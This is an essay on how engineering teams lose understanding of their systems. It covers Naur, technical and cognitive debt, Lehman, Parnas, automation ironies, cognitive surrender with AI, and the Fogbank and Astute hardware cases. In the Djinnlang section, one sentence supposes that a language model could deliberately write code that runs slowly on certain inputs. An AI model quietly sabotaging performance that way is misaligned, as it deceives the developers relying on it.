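# How engineering teams lose understanding of their own systems, and whether AI speeds the loss

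## What it means for a team to understand its system

Engineers eventually have to repair, extend or rebuild the systems they run. To do this they need system understanding, which is the ability to explain how their system works and why its builders made it that way, and to predict what a change will do. A team can lose this ability while the software keeps returning correct answers, so the problem appears only when someone has to change the software.

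Engineering teams were losing understanding of their systems long before AI, in hardware as well as software. The problem has drawn new attention since 2025 because teams now hand much of their programming to AI, including coding agents that edit and run code themselves. Engineers and researchers disagree about how much understanding teams are losing, how much the loss harms maintenance and correctness, and whether AI speeds up the loss or slows it down.

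### Naur's theory of a program

The usual starting point is a 1984 lecture by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, published as *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985). Naur argued that programmers mainly produce knowledge in their own heads, which he called a theory of the program, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary.

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur used Newton's mechanics as an example. A student who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration has the theory only if they also see how the law applies to a pendulum and to a planet, and can recognise new cases of the same kind. Naur held that nobody can state criteria for this likeness, just as nobody can for recognising a face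 or a tune. He concluded that a programmer's theory always goes beyond what the documents contain.

A programmer who holds the theory can say which real-world activity each part of the program deals with, and where in the program a given activity appears. They can also justify why each part is as it is. When somebody wants the program to do something new, they can see which existing facility the new demand resembles, and therefore where the change belongs. This matters for maintenance because there are usually several ways to make a change that all give correct output. Naur thought that only a person with the theory could tell which of them extend the design naturally and which are patches stuck onto it.

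His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. A team he called group A had built a good compiler for one programming language. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly larger language on a different computer, and decided to start from A's work. A gave B the annotated program text, much written discussion of the design, and personal advice. B's members worked out how to add the new features and sent their proposals to A for review. In several major cases, the proposals did not use facilities that the documentation described at length, but relied on patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. A's members spotted these cases instantly and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure.

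Group B finished its compiler successfully. Other programmers in the same organisation then took it over without guidance from group A. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible but that many kinds of unstructured additions had made it ineffective.

Naur's other case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran individual installations had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, yet they regularly ran into problems that the first group solved easily.

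These accounts are recollections, some second-hand, and Naur had no similar teams with better or worse documentation for comparison. The accounts show that thorough documentation fell short twice. The stronger claim, that no documentation could ever be enough, rests on his argument about likeness.

### Life, death and revival

Naur also described programs as living or dead. A program lives as long as a team that holds its theory controls all changes to it, and dies when that team dissolves. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, so its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a modification and nobody can respond intelligently. To keep a program alive, newcomers have to work closely with people who already have the theory, much as a music student learns an instrument by playing under a teacher's supervision.

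Revival here means that a new team rebuilds the theory. Naur called revival from documentation alone "strictly impossible", yet a few lines later he described revival as costly and likely to produce a theory that differs from the original and fits the program text badly. The two remarks are compatible if he meant that a new team cannot recover the original theory but can construct a substitute. He advised discarding the old text and letting the new team solve the problem afresh, which he expected to cost no more. But a team that only needs to fix a fault may find the substitute good enough, and much of the later disagreement is about how good a substitute people can get from written material.

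Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, contrasts Naur's view with that of the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Knuth's "literate programming" combines code with essay-like explanation, on the view that well-written prose can convey a program's theory. Burke argues that if Naur is right, a programmer working with a coding agent has to build and retain the theory alone, because the language model does not learn during the work and any continuity comes from feeding earlier text back in.

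*The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reconstruct design documents from the dependency structure and project files of existing software. A coding agent then rebuilt 29 Python libraries, either from a statement of intent alone or from that statement plus the reconstructed requirements and architecture. The fuller documents brought the division into modules closer to the original, raising a similarity score from 0.54 to 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match. They made no significant difference to behaviour. The rebuilt libraries passed 33.7% of the hidden tests in one condition and 35.8% in the other. Documents can therefore convey part of a design, but these were reconstructed from the software itself and could hardly contain reasons that the builders had never recorded.

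In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents ten pieces of scientific software that no longer worked. The strongest model, Fable 5.1, restored each one in at least one run. In two of the tasks, the researchers had deleted a core module, and the agent had to rewrite it from the remaining material. Fable 5.1 succeeded in all six attempts at these tasks, including three in which the researchers had renamed every identifier to make recall from training harder. These results weaken the practical case for treating an abandoned program as beyond rescue, but Naur meant more by revival. Liu and colleagues checked whether the software again computed what it used to compute, while a program that is dead in Naur's sense may still compute correctly and lack only a person who can respond to requests for something new.

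Another view is that the knowledge doesn't have to be in anyone's mind. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's phrase "knowledge without a knower" and argues that code is an unusually good medium for such knowledge, because a computer can check it by running the code. One of its examples is a simplified radiotherapy program that contains a constant, measured from the output of one treatment machine, and a test that repeats the measurement. If the machine drifts, the test fails, so nobody has to remember the figure. Tests like this protect facts well, but they help less with group B's difficulty, because several changes may pass the tests when only one suits the design.

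### Understanding, expertise and records

A team can lose three different things, which are system understanding, domain expertise and records of intent. System understanding concerns one system, while domain expertise is skill and knowledge in a technical field that an engineer carries from one system to the next. Records of intent are the specifications, tests and notes in which people write down what a system is for and why they built it as they did. Group B had the records and knew enough about compilers to produce one that worked, but its members lacked understanding of the particular compiler they were working on.

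A team can lack domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the field its software serves, even when it has other kinds of knowledge. In *A field study of the software design process for large systems*, Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe (1988) interviewed staff on 17 large projects and identified the thin spread of application domain knowledge as one of three problems that affected productivity and quality. In *A Multi-Level Code Comprehension Model for Large Scale Software*, Vans (1996) studied 11 maintenance engineers working on large programs and likewise treated domain expertise and prior experience as separate factors. A company can hire domain experts from outside, but only a returning colleague would already understand its system.

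Records can exist and still be of no use. In *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), an interview study at a national space research centre, one participant did not know which information was in the code repository, which was in the wiki or the team channel, and which had only come up in a meeting.

### Nobody understands all of it

No one programmer has the theory of a large system, though Naur often wrote of "the programmer" who has it. The projects in the 1988 field study were mostly military ones that took hundreds of people five years or more, according to C2 Wiki's *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*, a page of quotations and discussion by programmers. On about a third of them, one senior designer had remarkable control over the project's direction, and colleagues sometimes credited that person with having "saved" the system. One person quoted on the page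 remarked that somebody had to spend a hundred million dollars to put such knowledge in their head.

Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, cites the field study in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* and argues that a team needs enough shared understanding to change its system safely, but that software development has never required one person to understand the whole system. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) similarly treat a gap in one developer's knowledge as a problem only when no colleague can fill it.

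That makes it important to know who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory. Faraj and Sproull (2000), in *Coordinating Expertise in Software Development Teams*, studied 69 software teams and measured how well members knew where to find expertise, recognized where it was needed, and applied it. Teams that did this well performed better, even when the analysis controlled for how much expertise they had. The study measured teams at only one point in time, so it doesn't show whether good coordination improved the work or successful teams found coordination easier.

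If the relationship is causal, a team can lose understanding even if none of its members has, because people no longer know whom to ask. Storey lists this as a warning sign in AI-assisted work, where developers may each ask an AI instead of asking each other. Her article doesn't measure how often that happens.

### Four routes of loss

Naur's account of program death covers teams that lose the understanding they need because people leave. A team can also lack that understanding because its members forget, because the system grows beyond what they know, or because they never understood the code.

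The most familiar way for a team to lose understanding of its system is for developers to leave. Nassif and Robillard write in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* that when a developer leaves, knowledge may be lost if the others do not understand that developer's design decisions. Six of the ten participants in *Learning From Software Failures* described losing knowledge of past failures because developers often joined and left, and one of them expected an arrival and a departure every six months. A common estimate of a project's exposure to this loss is its truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave most of its files without a main author.

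A team can lose understanding through *forgetting* even if nobody leaves. Naur's fault-finders knew their system because they worked with it continuously, and he made that continuous contact part of his conclusion. The reasons for a design are probably easier to lose than knowledge of how it works. A developer who has forgotten how a function works can read it again, but the code doesn't show the designs that the team rejected. Naur observed that calling a program simple or well structured means comparing it with other programs that might have done the same job, and that those programs exist only in the programmer's understanding.

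In the case of *growth*, everyone stays and remembers, but the system changes faster than they can follow. Storey described this as a gap between a system's evolving structure and the team's shared understanding of it. She reports that practitioners, including the programmer Simon Willison, speak of getting lost in their own projects. She suggests this happens because AI makes it easy to add structure, so the structure changes again before the team has understood it.

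A team may also have *code that none of its members ever understood*. Developers have long used libraries they did not fully understand and pasted in solutions from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Storey argues that AI extends this habit to code that developers would once have written themselves. The effort of writing even messy code leaves its author with a partial mental model, and a developer who accepts generated code can skip that effort. Strictly speaking, the team has not lost its understanding of such code, because it never had any. In Naur's terms the code was never alive, and no former colleague can explain it.

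### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of debt in 1992. Technical debt consists of shortcuts in the code that make later changes take more work, as interest adds to the amount owed on a loan. Storey's model of a software system's health adds two other kinds of debt. Cognitive debt builds up in people when a team's shared understanding fades faster than the team renews it. Intent debt builds up in documents, tests and other records when the goals, constraints and reasons behind a system are missing or out of date.

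Storey's central example is a team of students on an entrepreneurship course. According to the technology publication LeadDev, she had encouraged the students to use AI to move faster, and they got products to users quickly. By week eight, one team had stalled, and simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed technical debt, meaning messy code and hurried work. When Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to fit together.

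The story is weak evidence. It concerns one team of beginners, Storey reports no comparison with teams that understood their code better, and by her own account the code may also have been messy. Storey (2026) first concluded, in a February 2026 blog post, that the team had built up cognitive debt faster than technical debt. The later article changes the diagnosis to "cognitive and intent debt" and adds that the students had failed to write down or communicate their reasons. Both diagnoses fit the facts she gives, which shows how hard it is to tell the debts apart in a real case.

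The debts also worsen one another. Without records of purpose, newcomers cannot form an accurate picture of the system. Developers who understand the system poorly make poor changes, which leave the code harder to understand, and they cannot write the missing records. Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt through automated refactoring and tests, but to speed up the growth of the other two. To counter this, she proposes practices such as walkthroughs of unfamiliar code.

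Not all authors use "cognitive debt" in her sense. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) distinguishes her sense from an earlier one, which concerns individuals' mental engagement and skill. The earlier sense comes from a study in which Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found the weakest neural connectivity among those who used ChatGPT. That finding is weak evidence about whether a software team can still change its product. Some authors prefer "comprehension debt", often for the gap between the code a single developer can produce with AI and the code that developer understands.

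Tavantzis, Storey and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, most of them by practitioners. They define cognitive debt as the accumulated gap between the software understanding that a person or team has available and the understanding that their current or future work requires.

Under this definition, a poorly understood program carries no debt if nobody will ever need to change, repair or explain it. The same program can create a large debt as soon as a new regulation requires a change, even if nobody has left the team or forgotten anything. The definition also makes the debt hard to measure. Researchers can test what developers understand by asking them to explain or modify code, but how much they need to understand depends partly on changes that nobody has requested yet.

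## Theories of why understanding declines, and why that may not matter

How much a team needs to understand depends on the changes still to come, and according to an old argument, the changes to a working system never stop. In *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, Lehman set out eight "laws" for software that does a job in the real world. He developed them over some twenty years, starting from data on IBM's programming in 1968.

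The first law is that people must keep adapting such a program, or it will satisfy its users less and less. No finite program can allow for everything, so its builders had to make assumptions about the world, and these become less accurate as the world changes. Installing the program adds to the change, because people work differently once they have it. The second law is that a program grows more complex as people change it, unless they work to prevent this. Each change builds on earlier ones, and unplanned dependencies between parts multiply. Effort spent simplifying the program leaves less for new features, so Lehman expected growth to slow whether or not the team does this work.

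According to Lehman's fifth law, successive releases of a program contain about the same amount of change, because everyone involved has to learn what each release requires, and a bigger release takes more learning. How fast people learn therefore limits how fast the system can change. If Lehman was right, coding agents may remove that limit, since an agent can write a large release that nobody on the team understands.

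Lehman's laws rest on little data. He had studied about five systems, with some twenty data points at best, and he admitted that he called the results laws because of a strong intuition. Derek Jones, who writes the blog *The Shape of Code*, objects that they began as a handful of observations about one very large project. The first two laws are easier to accept than the fifth because the reasons for them hardly depend on the data.

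### Ignorant surgery

Lehman explained why a program becomes more complex, but said less about why its programmers stop understanding it. David Parnas, in *Software Aging*, a 1994 conference talk, blamed "ignorant surgery". The designer of a program usually had a simple concept in mind, and anyone who knows it can find the places a change has to touch. People who don't know it make changes that violate it, and from then on a reader has to know both the original rules and all the exceptions. The people who make these changes never understood the program, and after many such changes the original designers no longer understand it either.

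Naur held that a program dies when its team dissolves, but Parnas described how a team can lose its understanding while the designers are still there. He also thought that poor understanding makes programs grow, because programmers find it hard to modify code they don't understand and add new code beside it instead. The next change then has to be made in more places. He had heard of products with more than 2,000 known, unrepaired bugs. All this came from his experience, and he gave no measurements of how common it was.

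A team that loses understanding of its system can end up replacing it. In Lehman's 1974 wording of the first law, reproduced in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (2013), a system keeps changing until replacing it becomes more economical. Coding agents may bring that point closer by making a rewrite cheap. But the team would still have to know what the old system did, and when Sas and colleagues had an agent rebuild Python libraries, it mostly failed to reproduce their original behaviour.

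### The operator who has to take over

Lehman and Parnas wrote about programmers who did the work themselves. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) asked what happens to people's knowledge when a machine does the work and they look after it. She wrote mainly about industrial plants that run a continuous process. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

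Operators of an automated plant usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than in normal running, but they have had less practice than people who run a plant by hand. Bainbridge argued that operators gain usable knowledge of a process only by controlling it and seeing the results, and can recall it quickly only if they use it often. She considered classroom teaching without practice a poor substitute. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

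Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people monitoring a display where little happens cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour. Companies sometimes made operators write a log to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the computer is faster and takes more into account. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

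Some writers now apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents that work under a human monitor, as *AI and the ironies of automation* does. Much of it fits a developer who approves an agent's changes for months and then has to find a fault that the agent cannot find. But the developer is often under less time pressure. Bainbridge thought the problem of taking over had a straightforward solution where a process can be shut down simply and cheaply, but was hard in cases such as an aircraft in flight. A software team can often restore an earlier version and take its time reading the code. The argument is strongest for failures that a team cannot undo, such as a fault that has been corrupting customers' records for weeks.

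*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a follow-up thirty years later, found that the ironies persisted even though technology had become faster and more reliable. It drew on published and reported cases, so it cannot show how widespread the problem is.

### Offloading and surrender

Bainbridge's operators once knew how to run the plant, but a person who works with AI may skip the thinking from the start. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) distinguish two ways of relying on AI. In cognitive offloading, people hand part of a task to a tool and keep reasoning themselves, as they do with a calculator. In cognitive surrender, they adopt the AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. A developer who has settled on a design and asks an agent to write one routine in it is offloading. A developer who accepts the agent's design because the tests pass and the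 explanation sounds sensible is closer to surrender. *Cognitive Surrender* (2026), an essay for software engineers, warns that most of them move from offloading to surrender without noticing.

Shaw and Nave tested the idea in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and most participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who had it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. When people consulted it and received a wrong answer, they followed that answer about four times in five. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers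 were wrong.

In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, while participants without pay or feedback rejected 20%. Code review and failing tests give developers some similar feedback, so surrender may be less common in software teams than among people solving puzzles in an experiment.

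Storey thinks that cognitive debt builds up through surrender, and that inflated confidence keeps teams from noticing it. She thinks teams have long had this debt but can now build it up faster. Shaw and Nave's experiments support her only indirectly. They did not measure what participants understood afterwards, and each participant had one short session with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. A participant who checked the chatbot's reasoning and found it convincing would also count as having followed it.

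Shaw and Nave call surrender "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that is right more often than you are can be the best policy. A team that defers to a good coding agent may well get better code than it would have written, but have nobody who can explain it. That is a problem only if someone needs to explain the code.

### Ignorance by design

Software designers have long tried to arrange systems so that most people don't need to understand most of the code. Parnas (1972) explained this principle, called information hiding, in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, using a small program that produces an alphabetical index. It takes lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and sorts the results.

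Parnas compared two designs for the same program. In the conventional one, each module carries out one step of the processing, and all of them work directly on the stored text. If programmers change how the program packs characters into memory, they have to alter every module. In the other design, each module hides one decision that is likely to change. Only one module depends on how the program stores its lines, so the same change affects only that module. Parnas also judged, though he called the judgment subjective, that a programmer could understand one module of the second design without studying the rest.

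Brooks, a prominent opponent of this idea, later accepted it. In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) recalled that every programmer on IBM's OS/360, an operating system that Lehman also studied, received the whole project workbook of more than 10,000 pages. He had once dismissed Parnas's concept as a "recipe for disaster", but twenty years later he wrote, "Parnas was right, and I was wrong." He still cautioned that bugs follow if programmers do not know exactly what the modules they rely on will do.

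A developer who cannot explain most of a system may be working as its designers intended, so a low share of understood code is not in itself a sign of trouble. But Parnas's method hid the inside of a module from other programmers, while the module's own programmer still knew it. When an agent writes a module, there may be nobody who knows the inside. Designers also have to predict what will change in order to put the boundaries between modules in the right places. In 1994, two decades after explaining the method, Parnas complained that he rarely saw software designed this way, and he expected even careful predictions to fail eventually.

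### The compiler analogy

Some developers expect that nobody will need to read code at all. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) reports that people who build software with AI repeatedly express this view. They point to the shift from assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, to C. Forty years ago, some programmers resisted C because it gave them less control. Today most programmers maintain their programs without ever looking at the machine code that their compilers produce. These developers expect that programmers will likewise no longer need to read code in languages such as Python.

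Trail of Bits rejects the comparison because compilers are deterministic and language models are not. *But LLMs are not deterministic!* replies that engineers have always built systems from unreliable parts. The reply seems right, and determinism is probably not the difference that matters. Even a language model that always gave the same output for the same request would have to pick one of the many programs that fit the request, and the developer wouldn't know which one it had picked.

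A more important difference is that the rules of a programming language fix what each statement means, so a programmer can work out from the source what the machine will do. According to O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, when a C or Python program behaves strangely, the programmer is much more likely to have misunderstood a detail of the language than to have found an error in the compiler. English has no such rules, and *Code Semantic Zooming* (2025) describes natural language as inherently ambiguous and underspecified. Suppose a developer asks an agent to email all customers whose subscriptions have lapsed. The request leaves open whether to include people who cancelled on purpose, or people who lapsed last week and renewed this morning. The agent's code has to do something in each case, and unless the agent mentions its choices, a developer can find them only by reading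 or testing the code.

Programmers also use compiler output and AI-generated code differently. Parnas pointed out that the runnable form of a program is only for running, and that people use other forms to understand and change it. After editing the source, programmers discard the old machine code and compile again. Teams that use coding agents generally keep the generated code and change the system by building on it.

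Another reason programmers could stop reading machine code is that compiler engineers still understood it. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, describes a production-ready compiler as the product of a software community as well as a piece of code. No comparable group understands the code that an agent wrote last week for one company.

### Replacing comprehension with proof

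Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, tried to make the analogy hold. In their programming language, people write only formal specifications. A language model writes the code together with a proof that it meets the specification, and a separate program, the verifier, checks the proof. The model must also prove that the specification is unambiguous. Write q(x, o) for the statement that output o satisfies the specification for input x. Then, for every permitted input x and any outputs o₁ and o₂,

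q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂) together imply o₁ = o₂,

and at least one satisfactory output must exist. To specify the largest number in a list, a programmer writes that the result is in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. The first condition alone would allow any number in the list, so no proof of unambiguity would exist and the verifier would reject the attempt.

With these proofs, the model has no control over what the program outputs. Developers don't have to read the code and can regenerate it whenever they like, as they do with machine code. Henniger and colleagues acknowledge that the model still determines speed, so it could write code that is deliberately slow on certain inputs. They also acknowledge that a bug in the verifier would leave the team relying on the model to write correct code.

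People also still have to judge whether the specification describes what they want. Brooks argued, in a passage quoted in *Conversation*, a dialogue about language models, that the hard part of building software is specifying, designing and testing the concept. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026) adds that a large system involves a great many small design decisions, which nobody can fully know beforehand. Proofs can therefore replace much of the need to understand code, but the team still has to understand the specification, which can also grow and go out of date, and the people who wrote it can leave. Most teams have only tests, which cover just the cases somebody thought of.

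### A worked example

Whether AI speeds up the loss depends on several rates, some of which it may improve. The invented figures here show how those rates combine. A team can explain 350,000 of its system's 500,000 lines of code, or 70%. In a year, it adds 50,000 lines and understands 45,000 of them, but it loses its understanding of 35,000 lines as people leave or forget. The table compares that year with two in which the team uses AI.

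| | Without AI | AI doubles new code | AI also helps recover old code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | 50,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| New lines understood | 45,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Old lines recovered | 0 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Lines lost | 35,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Lines explained at year's end | 360,000 | 360,000 | 390,000 |
| Size of system at year's end | 550,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Share explained | about 65% | 60% | 65% |

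By the end of the first year, the team understands 10,000 more lines than at the start, but the share of the system it understands falls because the system grows faster. In the second column, AI lowers the share by adding code that the team has no time to absorb, not by making anyone forget code. If developers also surrendered more often and absorbed 30,000 of the new lines instead of 45,000, the share would drop to 57.5%. In the third column, explanations of old code bring the share back to about where it would have been without AI.

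Deleting code helps too. If the team without AI had removed 50,000 lines that nobody could explain, the share of its code that it could explain would have risen to 72%. If the team keeps losing a tenth of what it knows and learning 45,000 new lines each year, it will never be able to explain more than 450,000 lines, however large the system becomes.

To fill in such a table for a real team, researchers would first need to measure how much of the system its members can explain. They could ask developers to explain a random sample of the code and predict the effect of a change, rather than ask how well they understand it, since Shaw and Nave's results suggest that confidence is a poor guide. They would have to repeat the test later to measure how much old knowledge the team had lost to departures and forgetting, and how much of the new code it had absorbed, with separate results for code written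 by people and by agents. If developers had used AI to regain their understanding of old code, the researchers would also have to check that the explanations were correct and that the developers still remembered them months later.

Counting lines gives all code equal weight. A team that can explain 90% of its system is still stuck if the next change falls in the other 10%, but it may never need to open a stable module with a clear interface. A better measure would weight each part of the system by the chance that the team will have to change it. Parnas wanted designers to estimate roughly the same probabilities before they divided a program into modules, and he thought textbooks had failed to teach them how.

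## Case histories from hardware engineering

A team cannot always foresee which parts of a system someone will later have to change or remake. In the early 1990s, the United States stopped producing Fogbank, a classified material in some of its nuclear warheads, and dismantled most of the plant that made it. The country needed more Fogbank within a decade.

### Fogbank

The United States ended underground nuclear tests in 1992 and turned from designing new warheads to refurbishing old ones. Engineers therefore had to reproduce parts that others had designed and made decades earlier. One of the warheads was the W76, which the Navy carries on submarine-launched missiles. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, was responsible for the work.

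*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration had few records of how its predecessors made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew how to produce it had retired or left, and the only old facility that remained was a pilot plant for small test quantities.

When the W76 programme began in 2000, the agency ranked Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process. Engineers would practise at the pilot plant in the meantime, and the agency would look into a substitute that was easier to make.

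The new plant was due to open in March 2005 but opened about a year late. Its schedule had no slack, the agency and its contractor disagreed about how to apply the safety rules, and the manager of the W76 programme had no authority over the construction. Engineers worked at the pilot plant until 2003, when the agency moved the money to other weapons. They resumed in 2004 and learned that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product, but they did less work than planned.

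The agency had dropped the substitute at the start because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests, and the computer models of the time could not show conclusively that a substitute would behave the same way. The agency was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. Its own report on the lessons of the W87, the first warhead it refurbished, described assumptions such as "we did it before so we can do it again" as often wrong.

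In March 2007, the agency discovered problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue" across its laboratories and plants, but still completed the first refurbished warhead a year after its September 2007 target. GAO put the overrun at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to fixing production and $23 million to developing the substitute after all. The other $24 million kept the assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining technicians' skills while they had no refurbished warheads to assemble. The $92 million figure sometimes cited counts the substitute twice.

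### What the original makers knew

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead's nuclear components, explained the failed batches in a 2009 article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". The new engineers had met faults similar to those the original scientists had noted, and traced them to an impurity that a later stage of production depended on. The old purification method had left some of the impurity in an ingredient, but the new method removed more of it, which made the product worse. Nobody had documented, tested or controlled the impurity in the 1980s, because nobody had realised it mattered.

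The original makers could therefore produce good Fogbank without knowing one of the reasons it was good. They did not need to know it as long as they kept the same method. Fuller records would have preserved what they knew but might still have missed this reason, since even their unwritten know-how may not have included it. Software can fail in the same way when a programmer tidies up one function and removes a quirk that another part of the program relies on.

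The Fogbank engineers ended up understanding this part of the process better than the people who invented it, whereas Naur expected a team that revives a dead program to end up with a theory that fits it badly. The engineers could test each batch against a known requirement, an advantage many software teams lack. They also had several years and the help of national laboratories.

Detailed records can still be very useful. In a magazine issue on preserving knowledge, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes the production records of Rocky Flats, a closed plant that built thousands of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. Staff there documented every process in detail, and the laboratory still uses their records to make decisions. This is the laboratory's account of its own work. The people using the records still study pits, so the example does not show how far newcomers would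 get with the records alone.

### Lost expertise or poor management

Not everyone agreed that lost knowledge caused the Fogbank delays. In May 2009, the *Los Angeles Times* linked them to declining expertise as Cold War scientists retired. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) replied that the audit showed terrible management, not a lack of technical expertise. Its main evidence was the auditors' statement that the agency might have avoided the delays and extra costs if it had followed its own plan.

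The reply quotes the audit selectively, with an ellipsis in place of the auditors' statement that the agency knew it "lacked the knowledge, expertise, and facilities" to make Fogbank. The plan the agency failed to carry out was meant to cope with that lost knowledge.

The dates nevertheless support the reply. The agency had planned for two and a half years between the opening of the new plant and the first refurbished warhead, and it took roughly that long. The engineers relearned the process at about the expected speed, but they started a year late. GAO also observed that the plant and the programme were delayed by almost exactly the same amount of time.

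Poor management and lost expertise are hard to separate even here, because some of what looks like bad management may have happened because the organisation no longer knew how to build a plant. The Fogbank plant was the first new manufacturing facility at its site in 30 years, and the auditors thought the lack of recent experience with construction and safety rules had made problems more likely. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments.

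The overrun is a poor measure of what the lost knowledge cost. It excludes the two years of relearning and the new plant, because the original plan included them, and it counts spending that better management could have prevented. The audit also doesn't estimate what the country saved by not running a Fogbank plant through the 1990s, so we can't use it to judge whether closing the plant was a mistake.

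The agency responded in August 2009 with a list of questions and answers, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It denied having lost the recipe or forgotten how to make the material. It said it had faced the difficulties expected in starting production of a complex material, but conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had complicated the task. It also said it had solved all the production problems and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

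The denial and the audit conflict less than they seem to. The agency may well have kept a recipe in the sense of a list of steps, but its engineers lacked the part of system understanding they needed, which was the ability to predict what changing a step would do.

All the parties except the auditors had something at stake. People who wanted the country to design new warheads could point to Fogbank as proof that refurbishing old ones would not work for long. NukeWatch, which favours disarmament, recalls that argument in its comment *Curating the Stockpile* but draws the opposite lesson from the Los Alamos article, that restoring production only took some emphasis. The engineers did succeed, but NukeWatch understates the effort, which included a new plant, an emergency programme and a year's delay.

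The same audit describes a less famous case, in which the lost knowledge concerned a requirement. While refurbishing the B61 bomb, the agency found that it could not reuse a plastic part because the part did not work properly under certain conditions. It spent $11 million trying to develop a better material and failed. Those conditions came from requirements the military had set in the 1960s, for a way of using the bomb that it had since abandoned. The responsible command took two years to tell the agency so, and another two to change the requirement. The agency could then use the original plastic, which it no longer made but could take from bombs it was dismantling. The records had survived and engineers followed them, but nobody had checked in time whether the reasons behind them still held.

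In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie asks what would make it hard for a country to rebuild its nuclear weapons after giving them up. He borrows a distinction between weak decline, in which production stops but the people, materials and institutions remain, and strong decline, in which they are gone or no longer work together. Recovery from weak decline can be straightforward. Fogbank was between the two, because a pilot plant and a few records remained but hardly any of the people did. Ritchie adds that an organisation's ability to pass on its know-how and train a new generation probably shrinks with time, so a gap of ten years may do far more damage than a gap of two.

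### Submarine designers with nothing to design

Fogbank involved one process at one site, but by the time work on Britain's Astute class of nuclear-powered attack submarines began in earnest, a national industry had fallen out of practice at design. The previous class, the Vanguard missile submarines, dated from the 1980s, and many of the designers had dispersed. The Ministry of Defence had meanwhile decided to transfer much of its responsibility for design to the contractor, and had let its own expertise decline.

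The ministry placed the contract in 1997. By 2003 the programme was in such difficulty that the ministry renegotiated the contract with BAE Systems, by then the contractor. Engineers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, helped with the design. The first boat entered service in 2010, about five years later than planned.

*Learning from Experience* (Schank, Lacroix and colleagues, 2011), a RAND study for the ministry, concluded that both the ministry and the private sector had greatly underestimated the effect of the long gap between designs, and had also underestimated the effect of shifting responsibilities to the contractor. These two causes acted together, so one cannot tell from this case how much of the delay came from lost skill. The contractor took on more of the design when it had fewer people who knew how to do it, and the ministry had fewer people who could have noticed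 the problem. Similarly, the Air Force officer in charge of oversight for the B61 lacked the expertise to see that the agency was departing from the agreed tests.

American submarine designers could help Astute's builders because the builders mainly lacked domain expertise, which the designers had. Nobody outside the American weapons complex could have supplied the missing experience with Fogbank.

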